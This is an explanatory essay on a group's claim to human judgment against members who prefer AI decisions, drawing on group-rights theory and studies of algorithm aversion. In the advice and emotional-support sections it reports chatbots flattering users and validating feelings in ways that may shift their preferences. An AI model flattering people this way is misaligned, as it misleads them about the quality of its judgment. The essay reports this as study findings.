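# When a group claims a right to human judgment and some members prefer AI decisions

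## The conflict between a group's claim and a member's choice

A right to a human decision is a claim that a human being, and not a machine alone, must make certain decisions about people's lives. Typical cases are loans, welfare benefits, bail and dismissal from work. *The right to human decision*, a paper on the law and ethics of the proposal, reports that supporters of this right include the African Union, Canada, China, the European Union, the United Arab Emirates, the United States and Uruguay, and that the bodies endorsing it govern most of the world's population.

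In most versions, the right to human judgment belongs to an individual, who can choose whether to use it. A union, a religious community or a town may instead claim that it must keep judging its own affairs, and that it will lose the ability to do so if it hands the work to AI. *The urban right to AI* (2026) defends a related right for city residents, under which communities as well as individuals could contest, revise and shut down the AI systems that shape their lives. *Political Decision-making, Lottocracy, and AI* argues that a society must authorise certain decisions itself, so delegating them to AI would undermine its autonomy as a group.

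A group's claim to human judgment conflicts with a member's choice when that member trusts the AI more. *A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq, 2020) describes how, in 2018, Flint, Michigan, gave up a highly effective machine-learning tool for finding defective water pipes. Under community pressure, the city returned to human decision-making, which had a far lower hit rate. Any residents who had trusted the tool had to live with the result too.

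### Three forms of a right to a human decision

The phrase covers three arrangements, which differ in how they treat a person who is happy with the machine.

A right to contest lets the person affected have a human review the matter after an AI has decided. Article 22(3) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law, requires at least human intervention, a chance to express one's point of view and a way to contest the decision. *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* (2025) gives the example of a bank whose website automatically refuses a loan. The customer can then accept the decision or phone to have a human reconsider it.

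A person requests a human decision before any decision is made, which is earlier than the right to contest applies. California's new rules combine the two. The California Office of Administrative Law approved the rules in its *Notice of Approval of Regulatory Action* (2025). Min reports in *The ADM moment* that from 1 January 2027, businesses that use automated technology for significant decisions must offer consumers either a way to opt out of it or an appeal to a human.

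Exclusion bars machines from a whole class of decisions, whatever the people affected would like. In 1978, France had a rule that no court decision appraising human conduct could rest on automatic processing of data describing the person's profile or personality. According to Huq, it seems to have had little practical effect. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024) is a current example, covering people who get their work through a digital platform, such as couriers and drivers. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law. Article 10(5) requires a human being to take any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account. That paragraph has no exception for consent, so a courier who thinks the software would be fairer than the manager cannot choose the software.

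A law's wording does not always settle which form it takes. Article 22(1) of the GDPR gives people a right "not to be subject to" significant decisions based solely on automated processing. *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* points out that lawyers can read this as a prohibition, which would be an exclusion. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) suggests a right to object, which is closer to a request for a human. Article 22(2) makes this difference less important for someone who wants the AI to decide, because it makes an exception for decisions based on the person's explicit consent.

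Only exclusion overrides a member who wants an AI decision. The right to contest and the request for a human both let the member decide whether to involve a human. A group that wants to preserve its own practice of judging has to claim exclusion, since its members could all choose not to use the other two.

Here, "opt-out" always means that a member of a group that excludes machines leaves human judgment and has an AI decide. Lawyers, including Huq, use the term for the reverse choice, leaving automated decision-making in favour of a human. That choice is called a "request for a human" here.

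### A mutual aid fund

In an invented example, a mutual aid fund has 10,000 members, who pay in regularly and draw on the fund when illness or a death in the family costs them money. Each member files one claim a year. Panels of trained members decide all the claims, and the fund's rules exclude AI from the work. Of the members, 7,500 are content with this, but the other 2,500 (the dissenting members) would rather have an AI decide their claims.

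Each claim concerns only one member. There is no opposing party, as there would be in a lawsuit, and the fund has enough money for every valid claim, so a ruling in one member's favour takes nothing from another. Flint was less clear-cut, because a crew that digs at one address first gets to another later. In the fund, an AI could decide 2,500 claims while the panels decided the remaining 7,500 as before. This makes the example a hard one for the group, because it can't justify refusing a member an AI decision by arguing that another member's claim would suffer.

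The fund can point to its collective capacity. A collective capacity is a group's working ability to judge its own affairs, and it consists of skilled people, practice, shared standards and institutions. In the fund, these are the members who have learned to weigh a doubtful medical note, the claims they practise on each year, a common understanding of what counts as hardship, and the training and appeals that pass this understanding on. *The urban right to AI* would give communities the power to withdraw an AI system's authorisation, but that power is worth little without such a capacity. If the fund came to rely on an AI and then withdrew it, somebody would have to be able to take over judging the claims.

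What counts as a human decision also matters. *The right to human decision* warns that the line between human and AI decisions is often unclear and that hybrid arrangements will blur it further. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) argues that a person who rapidly endorses whatever the machine proposes has no meaningful control, and proposes testing whether the person has the time, information, incentives and engagement to challenge the output. A decision by the fund's panel is therefore human if the panel works through the claim itself and could reach a different conclusion from any software it consults. A panel that merely signed off on the software's output would formally comply with the rules but get no practice in judging.

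Psychologists have names for the attitudes on the two sides. Algorithm aversion is a preference for a human judge or adviser over an algorithm, including one that performs better. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, used the term more narrowly for people's tendency to choose a human forecaster over an algorithm that forecasts better. The opposite preference is algorithm appreciation, a term from Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), who found in *Algorithm appreciation* that people gave the same advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm.

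The 2,500 dissenting members show algorithm appreciation, at least about their own claims, but the 7,500 don't necessarily show algorithm aversion. A member could think the AI judges claims better and still want to keep the panels, in order to belong to a fund that can judge for itself. The group's case therefore doesn't depend on anyone being wrong about how good the AI is, or on AI being bad for its users. *The social consequences of AI delegation* acknowledges that AI advice can improve poor decisions and bring expertise to people who could not otherwise afford it.

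### Who holds the right

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Group Rights* defines a group right as a right that a group holds as a group and that its members do not hold individually. The standard example is a people's right to govern itself. Many rights that come with membership, however, belong to individuals. For example, a student's right to use the university library belongs to the student, even though only members of the university have it.

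If the fund's rules gave each member a personal right to a panel hearing, a dissenting member could waive the hearing and the dispute would end. But the fund claims the right as a group, so no member can waive it alone.

The most influential account of how individuals can hold a right together comes from the philosopher Joseph Raz. It rests on the interest theory of rights, on which someone has a right when an interest of theirs is weighty enough to put others under a duty. In 1986 Raz set three conditions for a collective right:

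1. Some interest of human beings justifies placing one or more people under a duty.
2. People have this interest as members of a group, and it is an interest in a public good. They have a right to the good because it benefits them as members.
3. No single member's interest in the good would justify the duty on its own.

A good is public to a group when it is available to every member and one member's enjoyment of it leaves no less for the others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a city where heavy traffic endangers pedestrians. One pedestrian's interest in safe walkways is too small to oblige the city to build them, but the combined interest of all the pedestrians may be enough.

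The fund's capacity to judge claims looks like a good of this kind. Every member benefits from belonging to a fund that can decide for itself and notice when it has decided badly, and one member's benefit doesn't reduce another's. One member's wish to preserve the panels could hardly oblige 9,999 others to keep bringing their claims to them, but the shared interest of several thousand members might. Raz's conditions establish what sort of right the fund would have, but not whether that interest is weighty enough to bind someone who objects.

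Huq's work gives reason to doubt that an appeal to collective capacity can support the fund's claim. Writing about individuals who face decisions by the state, he examined four possible grounds for a right to a human decision: accuracy, the interests of the person judged, defects in how machines decide, and harmful effects on society at large. He concluded that none of them gives the right a secure basis, and he proposed a right to a well-calibrated machine decision instead, which would suit the dissenting members well. The appeal to collective capacity is closest to the argument about effects on society, so the fund needs a stronger version of that argument than those Huq rejected. The fund's small scale may help, because it has to show a loss to only one institution, which its members know and use.

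Philosophers also disagree about what kind of thing holds a group right. On the corporate conception, the group itself holds the right as a single entity with its own moral standing. The right belongs to the fund, and is "its" right in the encyclopedia's shorthand. This conception fits formal organisations best, because they have rules, offices and decision procedures, and remain the same organisation as members come and go. On the collective conception, the right is "their" right. The members hold it jointly but not separately, and the only moral standing behind it is that of individual people. Raz's account is collective.

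The fund could argue either way, but the two conceptions put the dissenting member in different positions. The encyclopedia illustrates the corporate conception with a football club that drops a player who is out of form. As a member, the player shares the club's interest in winning, so being dropped is in his interest as a member even though he personally wants to play. The fund could similarly tell dissenting members that, as members, they have an interest in the panels hearing their claims, whatever they personally prefer. Sceptics about group rights will not accept this. Jan Narveson, whom the encyclopedia quotes, insists that only individuals can literally make decisions or have values. On that view, the fund has no interest of its own for members to share.

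The collective conception avoids that objection. *Group rights and shared interests* traces the conception's appeal to its individualism, since it can treat both stamp collectors and whole nations as individuals united by a shared interest. But if only individuals count, the dissenting members count as much as anyone else, and it matters whether they share the interest in question. Some probably do. They want the fund to stay able to judge but prefer not to have their own claims judged that way, so they jointly hold the right that stands in their way. Others may not care whether the panels survive. The encyclopedia argues that a shared interest is enough to make people a right-holding group. If so, members without the interest belong to the fund but not to the group that holds the right, and the rule is a duty that other people have imposed on them.

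On Raz's view, the size of a group can affect both whether it has a right and how much that right weighs. The fund can still appeal to a large shared interest if 2,500 members dissent, but if 9,000 did, most of whom had no interest in the panels, it might no longer have a collective right, though a corporate right could in principle survive.

The collective conception assumes less, and it requires the fund to justify its rule by the interests of actual people, including the 2,500. They may argue that the fund wrongs them by refusing them an AI decision, either because the refusal is paternalism (interference with people against their will for their own good) or because a group right cannot bind the group's own members at all. Letting them go could also affect the fund's capacity to judge the claims of those who stay.

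## What experiments show about who prefers AI decisions

A real group might have far more or far fewer dissenting members than the mutual aid fund's 2,500. Researchers have been measuring how people feel about algorithms for over a decade, but few experiments put anyone in a dissenting member's position. The task participants were given therefore matters as much as the headline figure.

### Two early findings

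In experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues (2015), participants earned money for accurate forecasts. One task was to use MBA students' applications to predict how well they had done on their course. Before the paid forecasts, some participants saw a statistical model's practice forecasts and how far off each one was. Others saw practice forecasts by a human, who was either the participant or somebody else. The rest saw both or neither. All participants then chose whether their pay would depend on the model's forecasts or the human's.

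The model was the better forecaster, so it was usually the more profitable choice. But participants who had seen it make forecasts were less likely to choose it than participants who hadn't, even if they had seen it beat the human. Watching a human make mistakes put them off choosing the human much less.

Logg and colleagues (2019) measured how far people move towards advice. Their participants estimated a number, such as a stranger's weight from a photograph, then received some advice and could revise the estimate. Everyone doing a task got the same advice, but the researchers told some participants that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. They scored each revision with a simple formula:

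weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Someone who first guesses 160 pounds, hears 180 and settles on 170 has moved halfway toward the advice and scores 0.5. Participants gave extra weight to an algorithm's advice, but less so when they had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. Professional forecasters gave the algorithm less weight than lay people did, which made their forecasts less accurate.

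The two results are compatible, because Dietvorst's participants lost confidence in the algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, while Logg's participants had seen no mistakes. Neither experiment involved a decision about the participants themselves, although those who forecast students' grades had money at stake.

### When people prefer AI

Qin and colleagues (2025) included both papers in *AI aversion or appreciation?*, a meta-analysis that statistically pools 442 results from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. They proposed that people's attitude toward AI depends on whether they believe it is more capable than a human at the task and whether they believe the task calls for personal treatment, meaning attention to what is particular about someone's case.

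People preferred AI on average when they thought it was more capable than humans and that personal treatment was unnecessary (algorithm appreciation, d = 0.27, 95% CI 0.17 to 0.37). In all other cases, they preferred humans on average (algorithm aversion, d = −0.50, 95% CI −0.63 to −0.37).

The statistic d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals' ratings vary. Here a positive d means that the AI was rated higher. On a seven-point scale with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, a d of 0.27 means that the AI scores about 0.4 points higher than the human on average, and a d of −0.50 means that it scores 0.75 points lower. These gaps are modest. If ratings follow a bell curve, then even at −0.50 about 31% of the people rating the AI would put it above the human's average score.

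MIT Sloan's *Why our minds sometimes say no* (2025), a press release about the research, gives two contrasting examples. People readily turn to AI to forecast stocks, but patients often prefer a doctor to a more accurate AI for diagnosing skin cancer because they feel that medical decisions require an understanding of their circumstances.

The fund's claims, which follow an illness or a death in the family, look more like the skin cancer case, in which AI seems more capable but people want personal treatment. For this combination, the supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* reports an average of −0.43 after the removal of eight outliers. Most members might therefore still want a panel even if the fund's AI were known to judge claims better. That average comes from only 27 results, though.

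Results also varied widely between studies. In the setting most favourable to AI, the supplement gives an 80% prediction interval, the range in which four out of five new studies should land, of −0.14 to 0.67, so a new study could find mild aversion even there. People also favoured AI more in what they said about it than in what they did. The newest studies in the meta-analysis date from 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT, so they are weak evidence of how people respond to current systems, which are far more capable. If capability matters as much as Qin and colleagues think, people should by now prefer AI for more tasks, except where they want personal treatment.

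### Choosing who decides

In *Worse Than Human?*, Bambauer and Risch studied a situation closer to the dissenting member's. In an online survey, they asked 3,971 people in the United States whether they would rather have a human or an algorithm make a decision about them. Each person imagined one of four situations: a coffee shop picking the winner of a gift card, a bank considering a loan application, researchers selecting patients for a trial of a promising treatment, or a traffic court ruling on a contested fine.

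The survey first assigned each respondent at random to a human or algorithmic decision-maker. Respondents then read about the error rate, speed and cost of each, and chose whether to stay or switch. Overall, 52.2% ended up with the algorithm. Bambauer and Risch present this as a challenge to the common view among legal scholars that people always want a human.

The figure depends heavily on what the survey offered, however. In about half of the surveys the algorithm came with a better price, such as a fine of $200 instead of $300, and in about half it was faster. The human was never the cheaper or faster option. The share choosing the algorithm varied accordingly:

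| | Same speed | Algorithm faster |
|---|---|---|
| Same price | 38% | 47% |
| Algorithm has better price | 57% | 66% |

When price and speed were the same and respondents knew nothing about either side's accuracy, 65% chose the human, but a lower price was enough to make a majority choose the algorithm. Bambauer and Risch call the preference for a human mild, since respondents gave it up so easily.

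Accuracy mattered too. When one decision-maker had a high error rate and the other a low one, at least 74% chose the more accurate one. But some people would trade accuracy for money. When the human made few errors and the algorithm made many, 17% chose the algorithm at equal prices and 34% chose it when it offered a better price.

Respondents chose the algorithm most often for the bank loan (58.4%), followed by the gift card (56.4%), the clinical trial (50.3%) and the traffic fine (44.0%). The traffic court is probably the closest of the four to the fund's panels, because in both somebody has to judge a disputed account of what happened.

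The initial assignment also had a large effect. When price and speed were equal, 48% of people initially assigned to the algorithm kept it, but only 28% of those assigned to a human switched to the algorithm. The fund's members start with a human panel, so its dissenting members most closely match the 28%, who opted out of a human decision-maker even though switching would save them neither time nor money.

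The decisions were hypothetical, and the respondents were online workers who do small paid tasks for a living, so they may be unusually comfortable with software. But after the survey software rejected some workers for failing an attention check, more than twenty of them wrote to the researchers to ask that a human overrule it. Bambauer and Risch also left out the most serious decisions, such as criminal sentences. In their summary for Brookings, *When do consumers prefer algorithmic versus human decisionmakers?*, they note that the trade-offs affected only the person choosing, so the survey can't show what people would do if their choice weakened an institution that others relied on.

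### A real choice of interviewer

Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, studied applicants for real customer service jobs in the Philippines, working with a recruitment firm that hires for American and European companies. The firm found 67,056 of about 70,000 applications eligible. The researchers randomly assigned some of these applicants to an interview with a human recruiter and others to a phone interview with an AI. For the remaining 13,396 applications, they let the applicant choose between the two.

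Of those who chose, 78% took the AI. The share was 82% among people who applied remotely and 69% among those who walked into one of the firm's offices.

This is the largest majority for AI in any of these experiments, but the applicants were not choosing who would decide. Human recruiters made every hiring decision, using the interview and a standardised test, and applicants knew this. The equivalent in the fund would be a member who prefers to explain a claim to an AI and then lets the panel rule. The fund could allow that without giving up its right to human decisions, although panel members would get less practice at questioning people.

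Convenience probably explains much of the result. The AI could interview applicants whenever they liked, including right after the invitation, while a human recruiter had to find a time. That could appeal even to applicants who were pessimistic about AI. In a follow-up survey, 65% of those who expected AI to affect them badly at work had chosen the AI interviewer, compared with 77% of those who expected it to affect them well.

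Some applicants may have had reasons other than speed to prefer the AI. Of those who answered the survey after an assigned interview, 3.3% of the AI's interviewees reported feeling discriminated against because of their gender, compared with 6.0% of the human recruiters' interviewees. The numbers are small, but someone who expects a human to be prejudiced has a reason to prefer the AI. Applicants who chose the AI also had slightly lower test scores, averaging 47.5 out of 100 on the analytical test, compared with 49.8 for those who chose a human. They may have expected an easier interview, though the experiment didn't test this.

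Only 5% of applicants who had no choice about getting the AI ended the interview because they were unwilling to talk to it. It is uncertain how far these findings apply to other settings. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in recruitment, notes that the experiment covers one provider, one labour market and one kind of job. The applicants were also strangers to the firm, with no stake in whether its recruiters stayed good at interviewing.

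### Job seekers who wanted a human to decide

*Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2026) reports a conjoint experiment on the hiring decision itself. Each of 1,919 job seekers in the United States saw eight pairs of hiring systems and chose which system in each pair they would rather have evaluate them. The systems varied in several features at once, so the researchers could estimate how much each feature mattered.

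In some systems, the AI decided alone. In others, it advised a human who decided, or it screened applicants and a human chose among those who passed. The systems wrongly rejected 10%, 20% or 30% of qualified applicants. Some offered an explanation, an independent audit for bias, an appeal to a human or the chance to request a human from the start.

Having a human make the decision raised a system's chance of winning its comparison by an average of 27.2 percentage points. Cutting wrongful rejections from 30% to 10% raised it by 28.5 points, which was not statistically distinguishable from the effect of a human decision. An appeal to a human added 15.6 points, and the option of requesting a human added 12.9. Job seekers therefore cared more about a human making the decision than about being able to call on one. This gives some support to a group that wants human judgment to be the rule. But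 every system in the experiment used AI somewhere, so nobody could choose a purely human process like the fund's.

The preference for a human didn't grow as the systems made more mistakes. Human involvement was worth 0.285 when a system wrongly rejected 10% of qualified applicants and 0.239 when it rejected 30%. If people wanted a human mainly to catch errors, the value should have risen with the error rate. Wang and colleagues suggest that people value some procedures partly for the respect and standing they convey, although they caution against reading much into the drop. The lowest error rate tested was 10%, so the experiment can't show how people would compare a human with an AI that rarely makes mistakes.

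### Why the average is not a majority

An average effect of 0.272 doesn't show what share of job seekers wants a human to decide. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 people each compare the same number of pairs of systems. In each pair, a human decides in one system and an AI in the other, and the systems also differ in accuracy and other features. Forty people care only about having a human decide, so they always choose that system. The other 60 would choose the AI if everything else were equal, but their preference is so mild that their choice usually depends on the other features, and they choose the AI in only 55% of pairs. Overall, the system with the human is chosen in 67% of pairs, even though 60 of the 100 people prefer the AI.

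The system with a human then wins 67% of all comparisons, with 40 percentage points coming from the first group and 27 from the second, even though 60% of the people prefer the AI. As Wang and colleagues acknowledge, a conjoint average can favour one option while most people prefer the other, because it combines how many people prefer each option with how strongly they prefer it. Similarly, the finding that systems in which the AI decided alone won 32% of their comparisons doesn't mean that 32% of people preferred such systems.

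Wang and colleagues also found that, of the 1,911 people who saw both kinds of system, 77% chose those with a human relatively more often. The other 23% did not necessarily prefer AI alone, because eight choices are weak evidence of one person's preference. When the researchers simulated a population in which everyone had the same preference, individuals' results varied almost as much as in the real data (a standard deviation of 0.27, against 0.30). By a rough calculation from those figures, chance alone could make about one person in six seem not to favour a human. The share who wanted the AI to decide alone was therefore probably well below 23%, at least among the systems on offer.

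Wang and colleagues' result is less favourable to AI than Bambauer and Risch's, but the two surveys agree more closely than their headline results suggest. Wang and colleagues' systems didn't differ in price or speed, and when Bambauer and Risch also held price and speed equal, 62% of their respondents chose the human. Jabarian and Henkel's applicants got the convenience of an AI while a human still made the decision, which may be the combination most people like best.

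Both surveys asked about imagined choices, and what people say about a system doesn't always predict whether they will use it. The job seekers Wang and colleagues studied averaged 3.24 on a five-point scale for willingness to apply to employers that use AI in hiring, but 2.85 for agreement that those employers had a right to decide this way. A member who files a claim with an AI may likewise be putting up with it rather than preferring it.

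### Products and advice in late 2026

Recent experiments suggest that people do not simply dislike whatever a machine makes. In *Creative destruction*, published in October 2026, Conlon and Schwardmann set up a small market in computer games. People made some of the games with an AI coding tool, and an AI designed others on its own. In the first of three studies, buyers were willing to pay an average of 47 cents to play an AI-designed game and 37 cents for a human-designed one.

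Telling buyers who had designed a game made no difference to what they would pay. The premium for the AI's games was 6.8 cents when buyers didn't know the designer and 6.0 cents when they did, a difference well within chance. Buyers couldn't tell the two kinds of game apart, so the result can't be explained by their having already guessed the designer. If people had a general wish for human involvement, the premium should have fallen when they knew the designer. But buying a game doesn't involve being judged, so people could be happy to buy from an AI and still object to one ruling on their claim.

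*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, November 2026) reports an experiment on advice, which is closer to judgment. People decided how to split a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Some first discussed the decision in a live chat with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant and some with nobody. People rated the AI as more rational (d = 0.98) and more trustworthy (d = 0.92) than the human advisers. These gaps are far larger than those in Qin and colleagues' meta-analysis.

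However, the human advisers were other participants with no special training, and they wrote about 65 words per conversation, compared with the AI's 525. The AI was also more flattering, endorsing what the person was doing in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for the human advisers. A trained panel member who had read the whole file would be much stronger competition for the AI.

The experiment assigned each person an adviser, so it measured how people rated that adviser, not which one they would have chosen. Only 64% of those with a human adviser believed they were talking to a human, although the main results held among those who did. Despite the high ratings, average donations did not differ significantly between people who talked to the AI (£25.80), people who talked to a human (£28.30) and people who received no advice (£30.40).

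People who like an AI's advice may also not want it to make the decision. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), another experiment from November, participants could choose between AI advisers or refuse to use any. They refused more often when the AI would act for them than when it would only advise them on the same task. A survey of how many members consult a chatbot about their claims would therefore probably overstate how many want it to decide those claims.

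A second meta-analysis, summarised in the American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI*, suggests that personal involvement also matters. People who only evaluated advice showed no significant preference between human and AI content, while those who had to decide whether to follow it generally preferred human advice. That preference weakened when the matter felt remote from their own lives.

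Most members debating the rule at the fund's annual meeting have no claim pending, so they are more like bystanders. A member whose claim is about to be heard is closer to a decider. If the pattern carries over, more members would argue for AI decisions at the meeting than would ask for an AI decision when they fell ill. This is a guess, because the deciders in these studies were weighing advice rather than waiting for a ruling, and Jabarian and Henkel's applicants readily chose the AI when they had a job at stake.

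### How many members would dissent

The share of people who want AI to decide about them seems to depend on what the AI offers. Bambauer and Risch's respondents who started with a human are the best guide to the fund. Of these, 28% switched to the algorithm when it was neither faster nor cheaper, which would be 2,800 of the fund's 10,000 members. When the algorithm was faster, 46% switched, and when it offered a better price, 51% did. The invented figure of 2,500 is therefore plausible for an AI that only matches the panels. If the AI settled claims in minutes and the panels took weeks, the fund might have to defend its rule against nearly half of its members.

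Fewer people may prefer an AI decision on a claim after a death than on a traffic fine. The claim is more personal, and Qin and colleagues' results suggest that people resist AI in personal matters even when they consider it more capable. However, most of the experiments predate current AI systems or tested hypothetical ones with substantial error rates, so they may understate how many people would now accept an AI's decision, whether or not that preference is well informed.

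The dissenting members are unlikely to be a distinct kind of person. In Bambauer and Risch's survey, age and political views made no significant difference, though men were somewhat more likely than women to choose the algorithm. Wang and colleagues found a similarly small difference between men and women, no difference by age, and no sign that people whom an AI had already evaluated felt differently about it. The kind of decision mattered more. The same member might want an AI to approve a routine dental bill and a panel to hear a claim about a parent's funeral. Dissent within the fund would then depend more on the claim than on the member, and the number of dissenting claims would change from year to year.

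Preferences may differ more between countries than between individuals within a country. Qin and colleagues found stronger aversion to AI in countries with high levels of education and internet use, and stronger appreciation of it where unemployment was low. Most of the individual experiments described here took place in the United States, but the one with the largest majority preferring AI took place in the Philippines.

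Participants in all of these experiments acted as consumers, applicants or advice-seekers. None were asked whether an organisation they belonged to should keep the ability to judge its own affairs, so the results can't show how many people who would choose an AI for their own case would also vote to keep the panels.

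## How informed and stable these preferences are

A dissenting member's preference counts for more against the fund's rule if it is informed, stable and the member's own. An informed preference rests on accurate beliefs about how the AI and the panel would each handle the claim. A stable one lasts after the member has had some experience of the alternative. A preference is the member's own if it comes from what the member cares about and not from, say, a product that flatters its users. The same test applies to the preferences of the 7,500 members who are content with the panels, none of whom has seen an AI decide a claim in the fund.

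### Getting the source one did not choose

People usually get the source of help they ask for, so it is hard to tell whether they rate it highly because it is good or because they wanted it. Shi, Fang and colleagues (August 2026) separated the two explanations in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*. In two experiments, people in the United States recalled a recent emotional experience and chose whether to discuss it with an AI chatbot or a human stranger. About two thirds chose the AI. The researchers then randomly assigned each person an AI or human partner, told them which they had, and let them exchange messages for five minutes.

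Among people who had chosen the AI, those who got it rated the conversation clearly higher than those who got a human. Among people who had chosen a human, it made little difference which they got, and those who talked to the AI were, if anything, slightly more satisfied. A language model graded the chatbot's replies as equally empathic whether or not the person had wanted the chatbot. However, the humans were untrained strangers, and the conversations did not involve judging anyone.

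The conversation also changed people's preferences. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to the AI said they would choose an AI in future, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a human. The effect appeared regardless of which partner people had originally wanted.

A preference that changes this much in five minutes doesn't look stable, but the participants may have been learning. People who had wanted a human and got the AI came to rate its emotional support as highly as those who chose the AI had from the start. People who wanted a human and got one found their partner less supportive than they had expected.

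A longer trial with OpenAI supports this reading. For 28 days, 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The share who would choose an AI for discussing personal issues rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, and the share who would choose a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5% (people could pick both). The researchers assigned the topics at random. The preference for AI rose from 31.6% to 43.2% among people who discussed personal matters but barely moved, from 20.2% to 19.0%, among those who discussed impersonal ones. If habit alone were the cause, both groups should have shifted.

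Some of the change may come from the chatbot validating people's feelings. The more often it did so, the more likely a person was to prefer AI at the end, with the odds roughly doubling for each standard deviation increase in validation. This is only a correlation, and people who already like a chatbot may confide in it more. But if validation did cause the shift, the new preference is poor evidence that an AI would judge a claim well. The trial also relied on what people said they would choose, and the analysis included fewer than half of those who enrolled.

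The fund can't dismiss a dissenting member's preference just because it came from experience. The other members have only ever had panels, and their contentment comes from experience too. Bambauer and Risch found that respondents tended to keep whichever decision-maker they started with, whether it was human or AI.

### Seeing the advice first

In *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) tested how much of people's resistance to AI comes from not having seen what it can do. They had GPT-4 answer 20 dilemmas from The Ethicist, a New York Times column in which the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah advises readers. They first showed it one of Appiah's replies so that the styles would match.

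They divided 642 people into three groups. The first saw only the dilemmas, and 72.6% preferred to get advice from a human expert. The second also saw both pieces of advice with their sources, and 53.2% preferred Appiah's. The third saw the advice without the sources, and 46.3% preferred Appiah's.

Most of the initial resistance therefore seems to have come from low expectations, and a smaller part from the AI label. *Me vs. the machine?* (2025) isolates the label's effect more cleanly. Participants rated the same ChatGPT advice as less effective and less authentic when they knew ChatGPT had written it than when they thought another online worker had.

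But one weakness of the Wharton experiment is that the first group said whom they would like to ask, while the other two said which advice was more useful. Someone could find the AI's answer more useful and still want to ask a person. The groups also consisted of different people, so the researchers didn't observe anyone changing their mind.

Reading advice also shows people how convincing it is, which is different from whether it is right. According to Penn Today, the University of Pennsylvania's news site, Appiah himself attributed the result to the AI's persuasiveness and its having found a "cultural average". In a pilot, academics and clergy with expertise in ethics chose the AI's advice 55.5% of the time, which suggests that the preference wasn't just a matter of amateurs being misled, but the sample was too small to be sure. A fund could inform its members better by showing them how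 often appeals overturn each kind of ruling.

Even good information leaves some preferences untouched. Antoniou (2025), in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, models a person judging work by a human or an algorithm. The person accepts the work if its expected quality is at least as great as *c*, a measure of how much he or she dislikes work from that source. With normally distributed beliefs, the expected quality is a weighted average:

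expected quality = (*a* × prior belief + *b* × evidence) ÷ (*a* + *b*)

Here *a* and *b* are the precision of the prior belief and of the evidence. Suppose a member expects the panel's rulings to be worth 7 out of 10 and the AI's to be worth 5, then reads some AI rulings that look like 8s. If the evidence is as precise as the prior belief, the member's estimate for the AI rises to 6.5, and the member still prefers the panel. If the evidence is three times as precise, the estimate rises to 7.25, and the member now prefers the AI. But a member who also subtracts one point out of dislike for machine rulings would value the AI at 6.25 and still prefer the panel.

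Neither that dislike nor a liking for machines is a factual mistake, so evidence about quality can't correct either. In Antoniou's own experiment, participants assessed answers to economic questions and showed no tendency to favour those attributed to humans.

### Reasons for wanting an AI

Members may prefer an AI because they believe it is more accurate, because it is faster, cheaper or more private, or because they have experienced or fear human bias. Each reason calls for a different response from the fund.

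A member who prefers the AI because they think it makes fewer mistakes holds a belief that can be checked against the record, and should be open to changing sides if it is wrong. *Efficiency Rather Than Fairness Wins For AI Decision-Making*, a blog account of research at UC Berkeley, reports that 9,000 Americans choosing who should decide on bail and loans mostly picked whichever option performed better, human or algorithm, with a slight lean towards humans.

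A faster or cheaper decision is a benefit even if the AI judges no better than a person, and people seem able to weigh such benefits sensibly. *Beyond algorithm aversion* (Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen, 2025) reports three experiments on financial and romantic decisions. Participants traded control over a decision against a better outcome, and weighted the two differently depending on the setting. They showed little sign of a blanket aversion to algorithms.

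Privacy is more complicated because it concerns both who can obtain the data and whom a person has to face. On average, Shi and colleagues' participants considered an AI slightly more confidential than a human stranger (d = 0.17). But those who chose the AI thought it was more confidential (d = 0.51), while those who chose a human thought the human was (d = 0.47). Both groups were comparing the same two options, so at least one was probably misinformed. Those who chose the AI also expected it to be much less judgmental (d = 1.17), and that expectation predicted their choice better than perceived confidentiality did.

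The fund's panel consists of fellow members. Someone who doesn't want a neighbour to read about their miscarriage or drinking problem understands the situation well. Whether the AI's operator keeps the file secure is a separate question, which the fund can investigate.

### Expecting a biased human

Several experiments have tested whether people who expect discrimination favour algorithms more. In *Biased Humans, (Un)Biased Algorithms?* (Pethig and Kroenung, 2022), unemployed people could win 50 cents if an evaluator rated their job prospects above those of another participant. They chose whether the evaluator would be an algorithm or a human whose gender they knew. Of the 76 women, 66% chose the algorithm when the human was a man, and 39% did when the human was a woman.

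A second experiment asked people to imagine applying for their dream job. Among 164 women, 46% chose the algorithm over a man and 25% chose it over a woman. The difference wasn't significant in the planned sample (44% against 31%), and the researchers then recruited 200 more participants, which makes the result less secure. Unemployed men in the first experiment mostly chose the algorithm whether the human was a man or a woman, so fear of gender bias can't be the only reason for choosing an algorithm.

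In *Threat of racial and economic inequality increases preference for algorithm decision-making*, Bigman, Yam and colleagues (2021) asked Americans to imagine having severe COVID-19 symptoms and choosing between a hospital where a doctor decided who got priority and one where an algorithm did. On a scale from 1 (definitely the doctor) to 5 (definitely the algorithm), Black and White participants had similar baseline averages of 2.02 and 2.06. Among those who first read about racial disparities in COVID-19 deaths and evidence that white doctors under-diagnose Black patients, the averages were 3.09 and 2.40.

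Black participants went from a clear preference for the doctor to near indifference after reading a specific reason to fear human bias. The text didn't mention that algorithms can be biased too, although the researchers cite one that underestimated Black patients' need for care.

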